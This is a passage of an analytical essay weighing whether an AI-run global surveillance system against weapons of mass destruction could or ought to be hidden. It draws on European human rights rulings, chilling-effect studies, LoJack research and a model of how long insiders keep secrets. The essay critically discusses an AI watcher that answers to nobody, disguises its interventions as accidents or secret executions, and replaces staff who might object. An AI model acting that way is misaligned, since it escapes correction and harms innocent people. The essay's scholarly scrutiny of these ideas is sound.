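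Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, draws the line in roughly the same place. He thinks nobody minds a judge sealing a particular search warrant, but that keeping the law on searches secret would be intolerable. Something like this happened from 2006, when the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears the government's requests in private, secretly interpreted a public statute to allow the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Manes judges secret laws by how much they affect the public, how surprising they are, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last and how deep it is. By these tests the interpretation was a bad case, since it affected nearly everyone with a phone and few people would have guessed it.

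Pozen doubts that secret laws are ever very deep secrets, because somebody has to tell the officials who enforce them. This limits how secret the rules of a human police force can be, but it would matter much less if an AI enforced them, because a rule that only software applies could remain unknown even to the people who run the software.

Secret agencies are rarer than secret rules. Pozen mentions American "unacknowledged" programmes whose existence is classified, but these can sit inside publicly known departments. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, came closer to being a secret agency. It began work in 1961, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1992. But newspapers had written about it in the 1970s, so it was not a deep secret for the last two decades before the government acknowledged it.

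A concealed watcher would be on the third level if a hidden team inside a known government ran it. It would be on the fourth if the AI acted on its own, or for people whom nobody suspected of governing. The watcher could still count as concealed if the AI were famous, because users of a popular digital assistant might not know that it policed them. Even a secret agency usually depends on somebody in government who pays for it and can dismiss its director, whereas a secret governor might answer to nobody.

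The freedom tag belongs on the first level because everybody would wear one. Its operators could hide whose feed they were watching and what the AI had flagged, but not the system or its purpose. Bostrom's design would also reveal some of the targeting, because an officer may speak to the wearer before sending anybody.

The rules are harder to publish if the black ball is secret, because a precise ban would reveal how to make the weapon. A government could instead publish a general ban on weapons of mass destruction and keep the AI's list of warning signs secret. This would still be first-level secrecy as long as officers used the secret list only to decide where to look, and arrested people only under the published ban. In Xinjiang, the authorities interned most of the people the platform flagged during one week, so its hidden list was working as a secret law, even though the cameras and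 checkpoints were visible.

### What the European court allows

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled for almost fifty years on which of these secrets a democracy may keep. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these rights only in accordance with the law and as far as necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security.

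In *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open letters and tap phones without always telling the people concerned afterwards. None could show that anyone had tapped his phone. The European Court of Human Rights heard the case anyway, because otherwise a state could take away a right simply by keeping the violation secret.

The court then ruled for Germany. The judges accepted that telling everyone who had been watched could defeat the long-term purpose of the surveillance and reveal how the agencies worked. But according to the court's factsheet *Mass surveillance*, they also described secret surveillance as characteristic of a police state and tolerated it only where strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions. The case summary *Klass And Others v Germany* records that they required "adequate and effective guarantees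 against abuse". The Estonian human rights guide *Klass ja teised vs. Saksamaa* lists the guarantees in the German law that satisfied them. A federal minister or the highest state authority had to order each measure. Each order ran for a limited time, and officials had to apply again to renew it. They had to stop the surveillance as soon as they no longer needed it, and destroy the data once it had served its purpose. Independent bodies supervised the whole process.

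In later cases the court explained what it means by "law". A surveillance law must be accessible to the public, and clear enough to show in what circumstances officials may use their powers. It doesn't have to let people predict when officials will listen to them, because a suspect who could predict this would behave differently at the time. The court's distinction is very nearly the one between the first and second levels of the ladder.

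In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia. Russian law permitted blanket interception of all mobile phone communications, as the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2021) describes it, and gave no effective remedy to people who suspected interception. The security services also had direct access to the phone networks, so they did not have to show a phone company a warrant. The court did not require the services to always notify people afterwards. According to the case-law guide *Bulk interception regimes*, the court called notification desirable as soon as it would do no harm, and linked the need for it to whether people had effective remedies. People who never learn of the surveillance can hardly challenge it in court, but a country can make up for this by letting anyone who merely suspects surveillance complain to a body with access to the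 secret files.

*Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge numbers of messages and then searches them. According to Euronews (2021), the court found that this was not illegal in itself, but that Britain's version had violated privacy and freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that the intrusion grows in stages, from collecting the messages to searching them by computer to having an analyst read them, so the safeguards must cover the whole process. In Britain a minister, rather than someone independent, approved the warrants, and the applications did not say which categories of search terms analysts would use. The freedom tag system would work in similar stages, with an AI scanning everybody and officers watching a few. But its first stage would be much more intrusive, because it would put a camera in the bedroom rather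 than copy emails.

Publishing the rules isn't enough by itself. In *Case of Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), an environmental association challenged regulations that let Bulgaria's national security agency place "agents on cover" in private organizations. These agents hide only who employs them, and may not use surveillance equipment or arrest anyone. Vassileva (2026) explains in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* that although the regulations had appeared in the official gazette, the court unanimously found a violation because Bulgarian law offered no effective guarantees against arbitrary action. Two weeks earlier, in *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), it had objected to Hungary's covert integrity tests, partly because the person concerned could not see information about the test or complain to an effective independent body.

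The same Bulgarian agency lost again in *Case of Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026). In 2021 a minister announced that several authorities had been intercepting the communications of politicians and activists "nearly round the clock". Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights association, asked the agency whether it had gathered intelligence on him. It refused to say, adding that classified regulations set out its techniques and that all answers about its databases were also classified.

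Kanev also asked an oversight bureau, which wrote to five authorities. Three said they had not used special surveillance on him, and the other two sent classified replies. The bureau told him it had found no sign of unlawful surveillance, so he still did not know whether he had been under lawful surveillance. The Strasbourg court ruled against Bulgaria because the law gave people too little protection against the agency using their data arbitrarily or unlawfully.

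Some scholars complain that the European Court of Human Rights now mostly checks whether a mass surveillance system has the right procedures, and seldom asks whether the country needs it. This seems a fair account of *Big Brother Watch*, but it fits *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) less well, because there the court found it disproportionate to make a messaging service weaken encryption for all its users. If the critics are mostly right, a carefully supervised freedom tag might stand a better chance before the court than one would expect.

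If the watcher itself were secret, it would probably never be challenged in court. The court can excuse people from proving that they are being watched, but they still need some reason to suspect it. The German lawyers could read the law they were challenging. A whistleblower had first exposed the British system, a campaign group told Courthouse News, and Kanev acted on a minister's announcement.

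### Why depth matters morally

Scheppele thought that this dependence on suspicion made depth a moral matter as well as a practical one. The target of a perfectly deep secret does not know there is anything to look for, so she can neither protect herself beforehand nor seek redress afterwards, however careful or clever she is. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust. Pozen extends the argument to citizens, who cannot question or influence a policy they have never heard of and must rely on the good faith of the people keeping it secret. Even a legal right to see government records does not help much because, as Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out, it is difficult to request information that one does not know exists.

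People can challenge a shallow secret, as they did with the Bulgarian regulations. When the agency proposed extending them in 2018, the government held a public consultation. The national bar council objected that clients would stop trusting lawyers if any lawyer might be an agent, and the agency agreed to exempt lawyers in private practice. Kanev's association asked for outside supervision and did not get it, but Green Alliance took a similar complaint through the courts and won in Strasbourg more than seven years later. If the regulations had been secret, the bar council could not have objected to them, and some lawyers in private practice might have been agents.

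Concealment would also keep innocent people from contesting mistakes. A hobbyist whom the freedom tag system wrongly flagged could explain the battery to an officer. Under a concealed watcher, the battery would go missing in the post, as would any replacement, and the hobbyist would not know that anyone had intervened. Nobody could then tell the watcher that it had made a mistake. Pozen makes the same point about secretive officials, who never hear from the outsiders who could have corrected them.

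The harm a secret does depends on more than its depth. A surprise party is a deep secret that doesn't harm its target. In Stalin's Soviet Union, everyone knew that certain acts could send them to a labour camp, although there was no published list of those acts. Pozen calls this an open secret, and the Communist Party encouraged it because it frightened people into obedience. People knew about the camps but had no way to object to them. People can challenge policing only if they know about it and somebody has the power to act on their complaint.

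Scheppele's presumption against deep secrets can give way to a compelling reason. Preventing the devastation of civilization would surely count as one, if the watcher could not prevent it openly.

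## Reasons for hiding the watcher

Bostrom never proposes a hidden watcher, but an advocate of one could take much of the case from his arguments and the rest from research on how people behave when they learn they are being watched. Some of these reasons justify hiding only what the watcher looks for and how, while others would justify hiding that the watcher exists.

### Explanations that teach the weapon

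In the easy nukes story, the government cannot tell the public why it has banned physics, and the expelled students start guessing at the reason. With a concealed watcher, the government would not need a ban. Physics departments could stay open, and the watcher would interfere only with the few people who put glass, metal and a battery together in the wrong way. The government would not have to justify itself in court, and students would have no ban to puzzle over.

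Even a vague warning can be dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, separates "data hazards", such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from "idea hazards", where the general idea is enough to enable harm because a capable person can work out the details. He also describes "attention hazards", which arise because an attacker has many ways of doing harm to choose from. Pointing out the most promising ones saves the attacker a long search, even if all of them are already in print.

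Clumsy attempts to suppress information often draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In his later paper, he suspects that a public argument over whether to publish some bird flu research drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. But he adds that if anyone has ever suppressed a scientific finding completely, the public record might not show it. The known failures may therefore make secrecy look less effective than it is.

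A government can keep dangerous details secret without hiding that it does so. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classifies all information about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who comes up with it, until the government declassifies it. The act itself is public and does not explain how to build a bomb. An acknowledged watcher could likewise combine a public ban with a secret list of warning signs.

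The pattern of enforcement might still reveal the list. If inspectors turned up whenever somebody put a battery next to a piece of glass, people would notice. The operators could hide the pattern by also inspecting people at random, but that would cost money and annoy a lot of innocent people. A hidden watcher has a similar problem, because people could notice which parts keep going missing.

The timing of the announcement could be another clue. If governments suddenly announced that they would monitor everyone, capable scientists would infer that somebody had found a black ball, and some of them would start looking for it. Announcing the system years before anybody found one would avoid this.

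Keeping the danger secret also has drawbacks. Bostrom notes that people who wanted to publish the secret could argue that openness lets more people work on countermeasures, and could also complain that the government was "dangerously unaccountable". Hiding the watcher would not address the first objection, since people cannot develop countermeasures to a danger they don't know about. It would keep the public from making the complaint about accountability, but an insider who shared that complaint could still expose everything.

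Information hazards therefore justify the first level on the ladder of secrecy, where the rules are public and the details are secret. They justify more secrecy only if people could discover the weapon just from knowing that somebody was watching for it.

### Plotters who adapt

People who learn about surveillance sometimes change their tools. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi et al., 2026) cites a study of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. DuckDuckGo's traffic rose sharply from June 2013, when Snowden's leaks appeared. Most of the new users presumably had little to hide, and somebody planning to destroy a city would have far more reason to take precautions.

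Evasion is a bigger problem here than in ordinary policing because the system can allow so few mistakes. In the earlier example, 8,200 plotters each made one attempt a year, and the system could miss only about one attempt in 160,000. If one plotter in a thousand knew a way to evade the system that always worked, about eight would succeed every year. Plotters who had no idea anyone was watching would not look for ways to evade the system.

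A watcher that hides to gain this advantage cannot deter anyone. Nothing deters the apocalyptic residual, but Bostrom expects that extortionists and people who want to see what would happen would also use easy nukes. Many of them would give up if they knew about the watcher. Suppose that for each of the 8,200 people whom nothing deters, nine others would attack only if they thought nobody was watching. A hidden system would then face 82,000 attempts a year instead of 8,200. To give the same protection as an open system, it could miss only one in 1.6 million, a tenth of the open system's miss rate.

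A system that works only while people don't know about it can also fail suddenly. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, and designers of secure systems still follow this rule. The operators of an acknowledged system could pay thousands of people to try to beat it, but the operators of a hidden one could test it only with insiders. They would therefore know little about how it performed against people trying to avoid it.

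How much the operators need to hide depends on how easily people can get away from the watcher. Knowing about the freedom tag wouldn't help a plotter much, because taking it off would raise an alarm, so its operators would need to hide only the warning signs they look for and any blind spots. If an AI watched through mobile phones, a plotter who knew about it could leave the phone at home. Its operators would have a real reason to hide its existence, but it would be badly suited to the job even in secret, since some people leave their phones at home anyway.

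### Agreement that comes too late

Bostrom warns that a few reluctant states can hold up an international agreement for decades, whereas the world may have only hours or days to respond to a black ball. He thinks the political will may never appear unless spectacular attacks come first. If the chance of a black ball were 0.5 per cent a year, twenty years of negotiations would carry a 9.5 per cent chance that one arrived before the treaty. Hiding the watcher could avoid the negotiations, and it would also allow coverage of the countries that would have refused.

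At most, this shows that somebody may have to act without everyone's consent, which doesn't require secrecy. The dominant superpower in Bostrom's paper could impose its scheme openly, and the people subject to it would at least know who was responsible. Secrecy is necessary only if the objectors are strong enough to stop the system, as a state with nuclear weapons might be. Discovery would also be most dangerous in those cases. A nuclear power that found a foreign AI in its ministers' phones would probably suspect preparations for a first strike, even if it were promised that the AI was only looking for terrorists.

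Secrecy would save only the time that an open project would spend persuading people. The system would still take many years to build, and a secret project could not recruit openly or ask outsiders to find its faults.

Urgency could also justify a secret agency, on the third level of the ladder, but only until the government had time to explain itself. By Pozen's measures, a watcher revealed after six months would be a shallower secret than one never revealed. However, nobody can un-invent a black ball, so if no defence against it is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently and the operators could always say that the emergency was not over. Somebody able to enforce a disclosure date would have to set it in advance.

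### What being watched does to people

An open watcher would affect billions of people who never meant any harm. Bostrom suggests that people who thought everything they did was recorded might become guarded and stick to "a standard script" of acceptable opinions. Legal scholars call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful acts because they fear the consequences. According to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote in 1978 that the idea's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable", but Snowden's leaks later gave researchers a chance to test them.

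In a 2016 study in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for a chilling effect on Wikipedia's readers after the leaks of June 2013. He chose 48 English articles matching terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the views in the months before the leaks and another to those in the months after, then measured the gap between the lines and the change in slope.

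Monthly views fell immediately by 995,085, over 30 per cent of the total for May. The article on Hamas distorted the figures because its readership rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza, and without it the fall was just under 25 per cent. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month, so the leaks may explain the remaining 10 percentage points or so.

Other comparisons produced different results. Penney also compared traffic to 30 of the articles most likely to worry readers with traffic to a group of articles about domestic security agencies. In one analysis, traffic to the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent and traffic to the security articles by 19 per cent, a gap of only 7 percentage points. After he corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the falls were 25 and 7 per cent, a gap of 18 points.

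It is less clear that the effect lasted. With the Hamas article included, the long-term trend did not change significantly, but with it excluded, growth turned into decline. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praises Penney's method but points out that he counted only desktop views while readers were moving to mobile devices. That gradual move can't explain a sudden drop, though it could explain some of the slow decline afterwards. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney calls his findings "clear and compelling evidence" of a chilling effect. That is a fair claim about whether the effect exists, but its size and duration are still uncertain.

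An advocate of concealment can use the study because the NSA was already collecting data before June 2013, when readers learned about it. People seem to have read freely while they were unaware of the surveillance, and some of them stopped doing so when they found out.

Social Science Space (2016) describes an experiment that has since tested the effect more directly. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff examined whether reminding 224 American adults of government surveillance made them less willing to share unpopular political views online. Reason reports that some participants held back even though they thought the surveillance was necessary and that most others agreed with them.

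Festic and colleagues followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks in 2023. On 19 occasions they randomly gave each person either a news story about data collection or a story on the same subject that didn't mention it. For example, one story covered women who had deleted period-tracking apps because of American abortion bans, and the alternative covered the bans themselves. After reading about data collection, people were 0.17 points less comfortable on a five-point scale with sharing an opinion online. They were also slightly less comfortable searching for information and disclosing personal details. But people who had seen more of these stories over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than people who had seen fewer.

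*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, a much less free country, about protests, sanctions on Russia and the war in Ukraine. About 31 per cent preferred not to answer. A reminder that the government could monitor online activity raised this share by 3.3 percentage points. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and only 0.9 points among those who didn't, so the reminder mainly discouraged better-informed people from answering.

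These effects are small, and some studies have found none at all. Festic and colleagues list an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching people about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. But all the experiments used reminders, which are much milder than a camera in the bedroom. The participants also felt watched already. The Swiss volunteers' average score for feeling watched was 3.69 out of 5 even after the stories that left out data collection. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a freedom tag would affect people, though nobody has measured by how much.

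If knowing about the watcher would make people only slightly more cautious online, an open watcher that prevented the destruction of cities would be well worth it. If it would make them much more cautious, only keeping the watcher's existence very secret would avoid the effect. Hiding just the methods of a watcher that everybody knew about would not help, and might make people more cautious, since they could not tell which activities were safe.

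### Feeling in control and being in control

The protector god in Conn's summary of Tegmark preserves people's "feeling of control" over their destiny. The value of that feeling without actual control depends partly on what makes a life go well. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose only son has just died in a distant war. If the letter with the news arrives late, she will die in peace. If only experiences matter, the delay is good for her. But on other theories, he writes, people's lives are worse if they don't know about the things that matter most to them, so life in a "fool's paradise" can be happy without being very good. He adds that we might treasure our privacy for its own sake. In that case, a watcher could harm people who never found out about it.

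For most people, the feeling of freedom would be largely accurate. Someone who never went near a black ball could choose a career, a partner and a religion exactly as before. The illusion would be much greater for a chemist if the watcher kept making her experiments fail because she was unknowingly getting close to a weapon. She might decide she had no talent and leave the field, and this would feel like her own decision.

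A hidden watcher would also mislead people about their collective decisions. A country could reject freedom tags in a referendum and believe it had protected its liberty, while the watcher kept monitoring voters through their phones. An advocate could reply that people would rather be alive and mistaken than dead, which is no doubt true, but an acknowledged watcher that worked would also keep them alive, without deceiving them about the effect of their vote.

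A hidden watcher would avoid the chilling effect only while it stayed hidden, and would probably cause a worse one if people found out. Penney's readers learned that somebody might be keeping records of what they read, whereas the chemist would learn that somebody had been ruining her experiments. People everywhere would start to wonder whether the watcher had caused old failures and lost parcels that were really bad luck. The operators would no doubt promise to behave better, but Karpa's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would help. He told a third group that encryption kept their answers confidential, and they were no more willing to answer. One sentence in a survey is a weak test of reassurance, but the Kazakh participants, unlike the public after exposure, had not just discovered that the people reassuring them had deceived them for years.

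### A key nobody knows about

If the monitoring system were secret, a coup leader would not think to look for it, and a newly elected strongman would not know that it had keyholders to replace. Bostrom recalls that when Communist hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they at one point held all three of the briefcases that controlled the country's nuclear weapons. They could take the briefcases because they knew about them. Sanchez's fear about compulsory cameras also assumes that whoever seizes power knows about the cameras.

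Secrecy protects the system only from outsiders. The people best placed to abuse it would already know about it, and there would be fewer insiders to object to a bad order. Secrecy also doesn't prevent mistakes or a gradual change in what the watcher does. An AI that began by stopping bombers might, after an update, start stopping riots and then strikes. Strikers who knew about it would complain, but those who didn't would blame the bus company and the phone network when their buses broke down and their messages failed to arrive.

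Secrecy could increase the chance of permanent tyranny even if it made a takeover less likely. In an earlier example, the system had a 10 per cent chance of falling into an abuser's hands, and one takeover in five was permanent, so the chance of permanent tyranny was 2 per cent. Suppose hiding the system cuts the chance of a takeover to 4 per cent, but four takeovers in five are then permanent because people can't organize against something they have never heard of. The chance of permanent tyranny rises to 3.2 per cent.

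The designers of an acknowledged system could get some of the same protection by hiding only the names of its keyholders and the location of its control rooms. A coup leader would know that five people held the keys, but not whom to arrest. This is weaker than hiding the whole system, because whoever appoints the keyholders could betray them. But outsiders could still ask whether the system was following its rules.

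Concealment protects best against capture on the fourth level of the ladder, where the AI answers to nobody and no one holds a key that could be stolen. This also means that nobody could correct the AI if it went wrong.

### Secret methods or a secret watcher

Information hazards and evasion both directly affect whether the policing would work, but in most cases they support only keeping its methods secret, under public rules. The shortage of time could justify hiding the watcher itself for a limited period. Only the arguments about ordinary life and about capture support hiding it permanently. They imply that a hidden watcher might do less harm while it worked, but not that an acknowledged one would fail to stop an attack.

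This makes it harder to overcome Scheppele's presumption against deep secrets. Preventing the devastation of civilization would be a compelling reason for one, but sparing people some self-censorship is much weaker. Preventing a permanent tyranny might be compelling enough, if outsiders who could seize the system were more dangerous than the insiders who ran it. But the public could not judge which group was more dangerous if it had never heard of the system, and the insiders would be judging themselves.

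## Whether such policing could be hidden

The reasons for hiding the watcher hold only if it could still work while hidden. Several steps in Bostrom's freedom tag system depend on people knowing about it. A hidden watcher would have to do without those steps or find secret substitutes.

### Going through the steps

| Part of the freedom tag system | Does it survive concealment? |
|---|---|
| Tag around the neck | No, the watcher would need devices people already own |
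| Ban on taking the tag off | No |
| Continuous upload | Yes, if nobody notices the traffic |
| AI analysis | Yes |
| Monitoring stations | Only with few staff |
| Questions over the audio link | No |
| Repeated warnings | No |
| Visit from an inspector, police unit or drone | Only under a false pretext |
| Arrest and penalty | Only with a false account of how the police found the suspect |
| Citizen panels | No |
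| Tips from the public | Only those that people give to the ordinary police |

Without the tag, the watcher would depend on phones, cars and cameras, and it could not order anyone to stay near them. If 1 per cent of the 8,200 plotters in the earlier example happened to work out of range of any device, the watcher would miss 82 attempts a year, however good its AI was.

The police could still arrest a plotter on a genuine charge, since building a weapon of mass destruction is already illegal. But a defence lawyer would ask what had led them to the plotter, and the police would have to lie in court or drop the case. They might get away with either once, but would be much less likely to in thousands of trials around the world.

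The citizen panels would be the hardest part to hide, because nearly everyone on Earth would soon have served on one. People also couldn't report a suspicious neighbour to an organization they had never heard of, but they could still call the police, and the watcher might read the report.

### Guessing instead of asking

A hidden watcher could not ask someone with a battery and a piece of glass whether they were only mending a torch. It could search their purchases, messages and conversations for signs of a broken torch, but it would then learn far more about innocent people than the open system needs to. It would also have to identify them, because nobody can match a video clip to a person's messages without knowing who the person is. Bostrom's design, by contrast, can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them.

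More data would not settle every case. In the earlier illustration, the AI raised 820,000 false alarms a day. Suppose officers could dismiss 99 per cent of them just by watching, but would want to question the wearer in the other 8,200 cases. If they can't ask questions, they must either step in or ignore these cases. Stepping in every time would mean interfering with innocent people about three million times a year. Ignoring them all would let 82 plotters a year get through, if one real plot in a hundred looked equally doubtful.

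When the weapon can destroy a city, the operators would strongly prefer to intervene. Even if the extra data resolved nine-tenths of the doubtful cases, they would still interfere with innocent people about 300,000 times a year, or more than 36 times for every plotter. They could also question people covertly, for example by posing as a stranger in an online forum. But people often ignore strangers, and a plotter would lie.

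### Interventions disguised as accidents

A hidden watcher can't tell people why it has stopped them, so each intervention has to look like bad luck. This is possible only if the watcher controls something the plotter still needs. If a plotter orders an unusual chemical, for example, the watcher can make the order go missing. In the easy nukes scenario, the plotter may already have the glass, metal and battery at home. An AI that watches through the plotter's phone can't remove them, so it would have to send a person or a drone, which most people would recognize as deliberate.

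Staged accidents therefore work best against weapons that need special materials, machines or online services, but so do licences and customer checks. The case for watching everyone depends on weapons that people can make from common ingredients, and those are the hardest to stop with a staged accident.

Accidents also leave the plotter free to try again. If each of the 8,200 plotters tried once a month instead of once a year, there would be 98,400 attempts a year. For a 95 per cent chance that none succeeded that year, the watcher could miss only one attempt in 1.9 million, instead of one in 160,000. An open system prevents most repeat attempts by arresting the plotters.

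Some plotters would probably give up after several failures and decide that the weapon doesn't work. Concealment has an advantage here, because a plotter who is openly arrested learns that somebody took the plot seriously. But others would persist, and the watcher could stop them for good only by getting them jailed on some other charge or by killing them. A staged fatal accident would be the most reliable disguised intervention, but it would also be a secret execution without trial. With 36 innocent targets for every plotter, nearly all the dead would be innocent.

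### Why Bentham's prisoners behaved

A hidden system also can't frighten anyone into obeying the law. In *Panopticon*, a series of letters from 1787, Bentham explained that an inspector would ideally watch every prisoner at every moment. Since this was impossible, the next best thing was for prisoners to believe they were being watched and have no way of checking. He put the cells around the edge of a circular building and the inspector in the middle, behind blinds. He called the effect "the apparent omnipresence of the inspector".

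In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the philosopher Michel Foucault summed up Bentham's principle as power that is "visible and unverifiable". Prisoners can see that somebody has the power to watch them, but not whether anyone is using it. Foucault wrote that a perfect system of this kind would make the actual use of power unnecessary. But nobody would know about the power of a concealed watcher, so its operators would have to use it against every plot.

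Bentham didn't think a bluff would work for long. He expected prisoners to try small offences and then larger ones, and so learn how strict the inspection was. He therefore wanted the inspector to actually watch each prisoner as much of the time as possible. He also thought strict inspection would make prisons more humane. Nobody would start digging through a wall if the inspector was likely to see the first move, so the prison wouldn't need irons. A hidden regime can't become gentler in this way, because people who don't know about it have no reason to hold back.

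Hidden policing would not deter anyone, so it would face all 82,000 potential attackers in the earlier example, not only the 8,200 whom nothing deters. If each of them tried once a month, the watcher could miss no more than one attempt in 19 million.

### Hidden cameras and hidden trackers

A system can hide a great deal and still deter people if they know it exists. From July 1998 to June 1999, the police in one region of New Zealand hid speed cameras on rural roads and told the public they were doing so. Compared with the rest of the country, where the cameras were highly visible, the crash rate on open roads fell by 11 per cent and casualties by 19 per cent, according to the *Hidden speed camera trial evaluation report*. *Further results trial comparing hidden speed camera programme visible camera operation* reports that the improvement lasted at least two years. But the police also issued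 four times as many speeding tickets, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the cameras.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1997), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden somewhere in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch on the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell which cars have a LoJack, but they know that some do.

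NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. The buyers and their insurers received less than a tenth of the benefit. The rest went to other people, because thieves who feared LoJack stole fewer cars of every kind.

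Very few cars needed to have the device. *Lojack*, a set of university teaching slides on the study, puts the share at about 2 per cent five years after LoJack reached a city. Somebody who steals one car can ignore a risk that small, but it adds up for a professional. If 3 per cent of cars have a LoJack, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of taking at least one that has the device.

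Part of the fall in theft may have come from arrests and raids rather than deterrence, since these would have reduced theft even if no thief had heard of LoJack. The police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with a LoJack, compared with about 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and made three times as many arrests per theft. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack helped them break up 53 "chop shops", where criminals took stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. But a watcher that disguised its interventions as accidents would lose most of the benefit of arrests and raids too.

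A later study in Mexico, Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), better isolates the effect of what thieves know. Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. The device was as well hidden as in the United States, but thieves knew which models to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro found that the risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for cars with the device. Thieves stole about 119 fewer of them a year, but took about 22 more cars of the same models in states where LoJack didn't operate. He found no clear shift to other models.

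The American thieves didn't know which cars to avoid, so they became more cautious about all of them, while the Mexican thieves mainly avoided the advertised ones. Neither study covers a city where LoJack was a complete secret, but thieves there would have had no reason to change their behaviour, at least until the police started catching them.

### How long insiders keep quiet

The people who run a hidden system also have to keep it secret. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a model of how long a group can do this. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart. He assumes that each insider has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If a constant number of people, N, know the secret, the chance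 that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one insider leaks in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each came out:

| Secret | Insiders assumed | Years until exposure | Leaks per million insiders a year |
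|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials denied penicillin to men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At a rate of 4 leaks per million insiders a year, a staff of 25,000, close to the earlier estimate for the freedom officers, would have a 9.5 per cent chance of a leak each year. The half-life of the secret, the time until the chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent, would be ln 2 ÷ 0.095, or about 7 years. With only 100 insiders, the yearly chance would be 0.04 per cent and the half-life about 1,700 years.

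An operator who wanted the secret never to come out would care more about when the risk of exposure reached 5 per cent than when it reached 50 per cent. The larger group would reach 5 per cent in less than seven months, and the smaller one in about 128 years. The estimate for the smaller group assumes that people forget the secret when they leave. If the system had 100 posts, and people served for ten years and lived for another thirty, about 400 people would know the secret at any time, and its half-life would be about 430 years. At the FBI's leak rate, even a secret kept by 100 insiders would have a half-life of only 29 years.

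The magazine Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought the original paper's mathematics was wrong. In that paper, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the insiders died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by integrating the risk over time whenever the number of insiders changes. The formula for a constant number of insiders stayed the same.

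That formula still treats the probability of a leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks. It therefore never predicts more than one leak a year, and gives even ten million insiders a 50 per cent chance of keeping quiet for eight months. Using the expected number instead makes little difference in the two cases here. It shortens the larger group's half-life from 7.3 to 6.9 years and leaves the smaller group's almost the same.

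The data are a bigger weakness. All three secrets came out, so the estimates leave out secrets that insiders have kept, and the true leak rate may be much lower, as Grimes admits. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, quotes David Coady's objection that nobody has good reason to believe most conspiracies end in exposure. But Grimes also counted the NSA's entire staff as insiders, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM, and a smaller number would imply a higher leak rate. Nobody knows which error is larger. The figure of 1,700 years also extrapolates far beyond the data, since the three secrets lasted between 6 and 25 years.

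A leak may not be enough to expose a secret. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee experiment in the mid-1960s, but it didn't become a public scandal until 1972. Someone who claimed that an invisible AI was making people's parcels disappear would have even more trouble being taken seriously.

### Staff who cannot object

The difference between 7 years and 1,700 years comes entirely from the number of people who know. If AI did the work of the other 24,900 people, a worldwide monitoring system might be no harder to keep secret than a small office.

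The people most likely to leak the secret are often the ones most likely to refuse a bad order. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment and Frederic Whitehurst exposed the FBI's laboratory. All three were insiders who thought what they saw was wrong, and Whitehurst had first written hundreds of letters to his superiors. The leak rate in Grimes's model therefore partly measures how willing insiders are to act on conscience. An operator who replaced such people to protect the secret would also remove a check on how the system's power was used.

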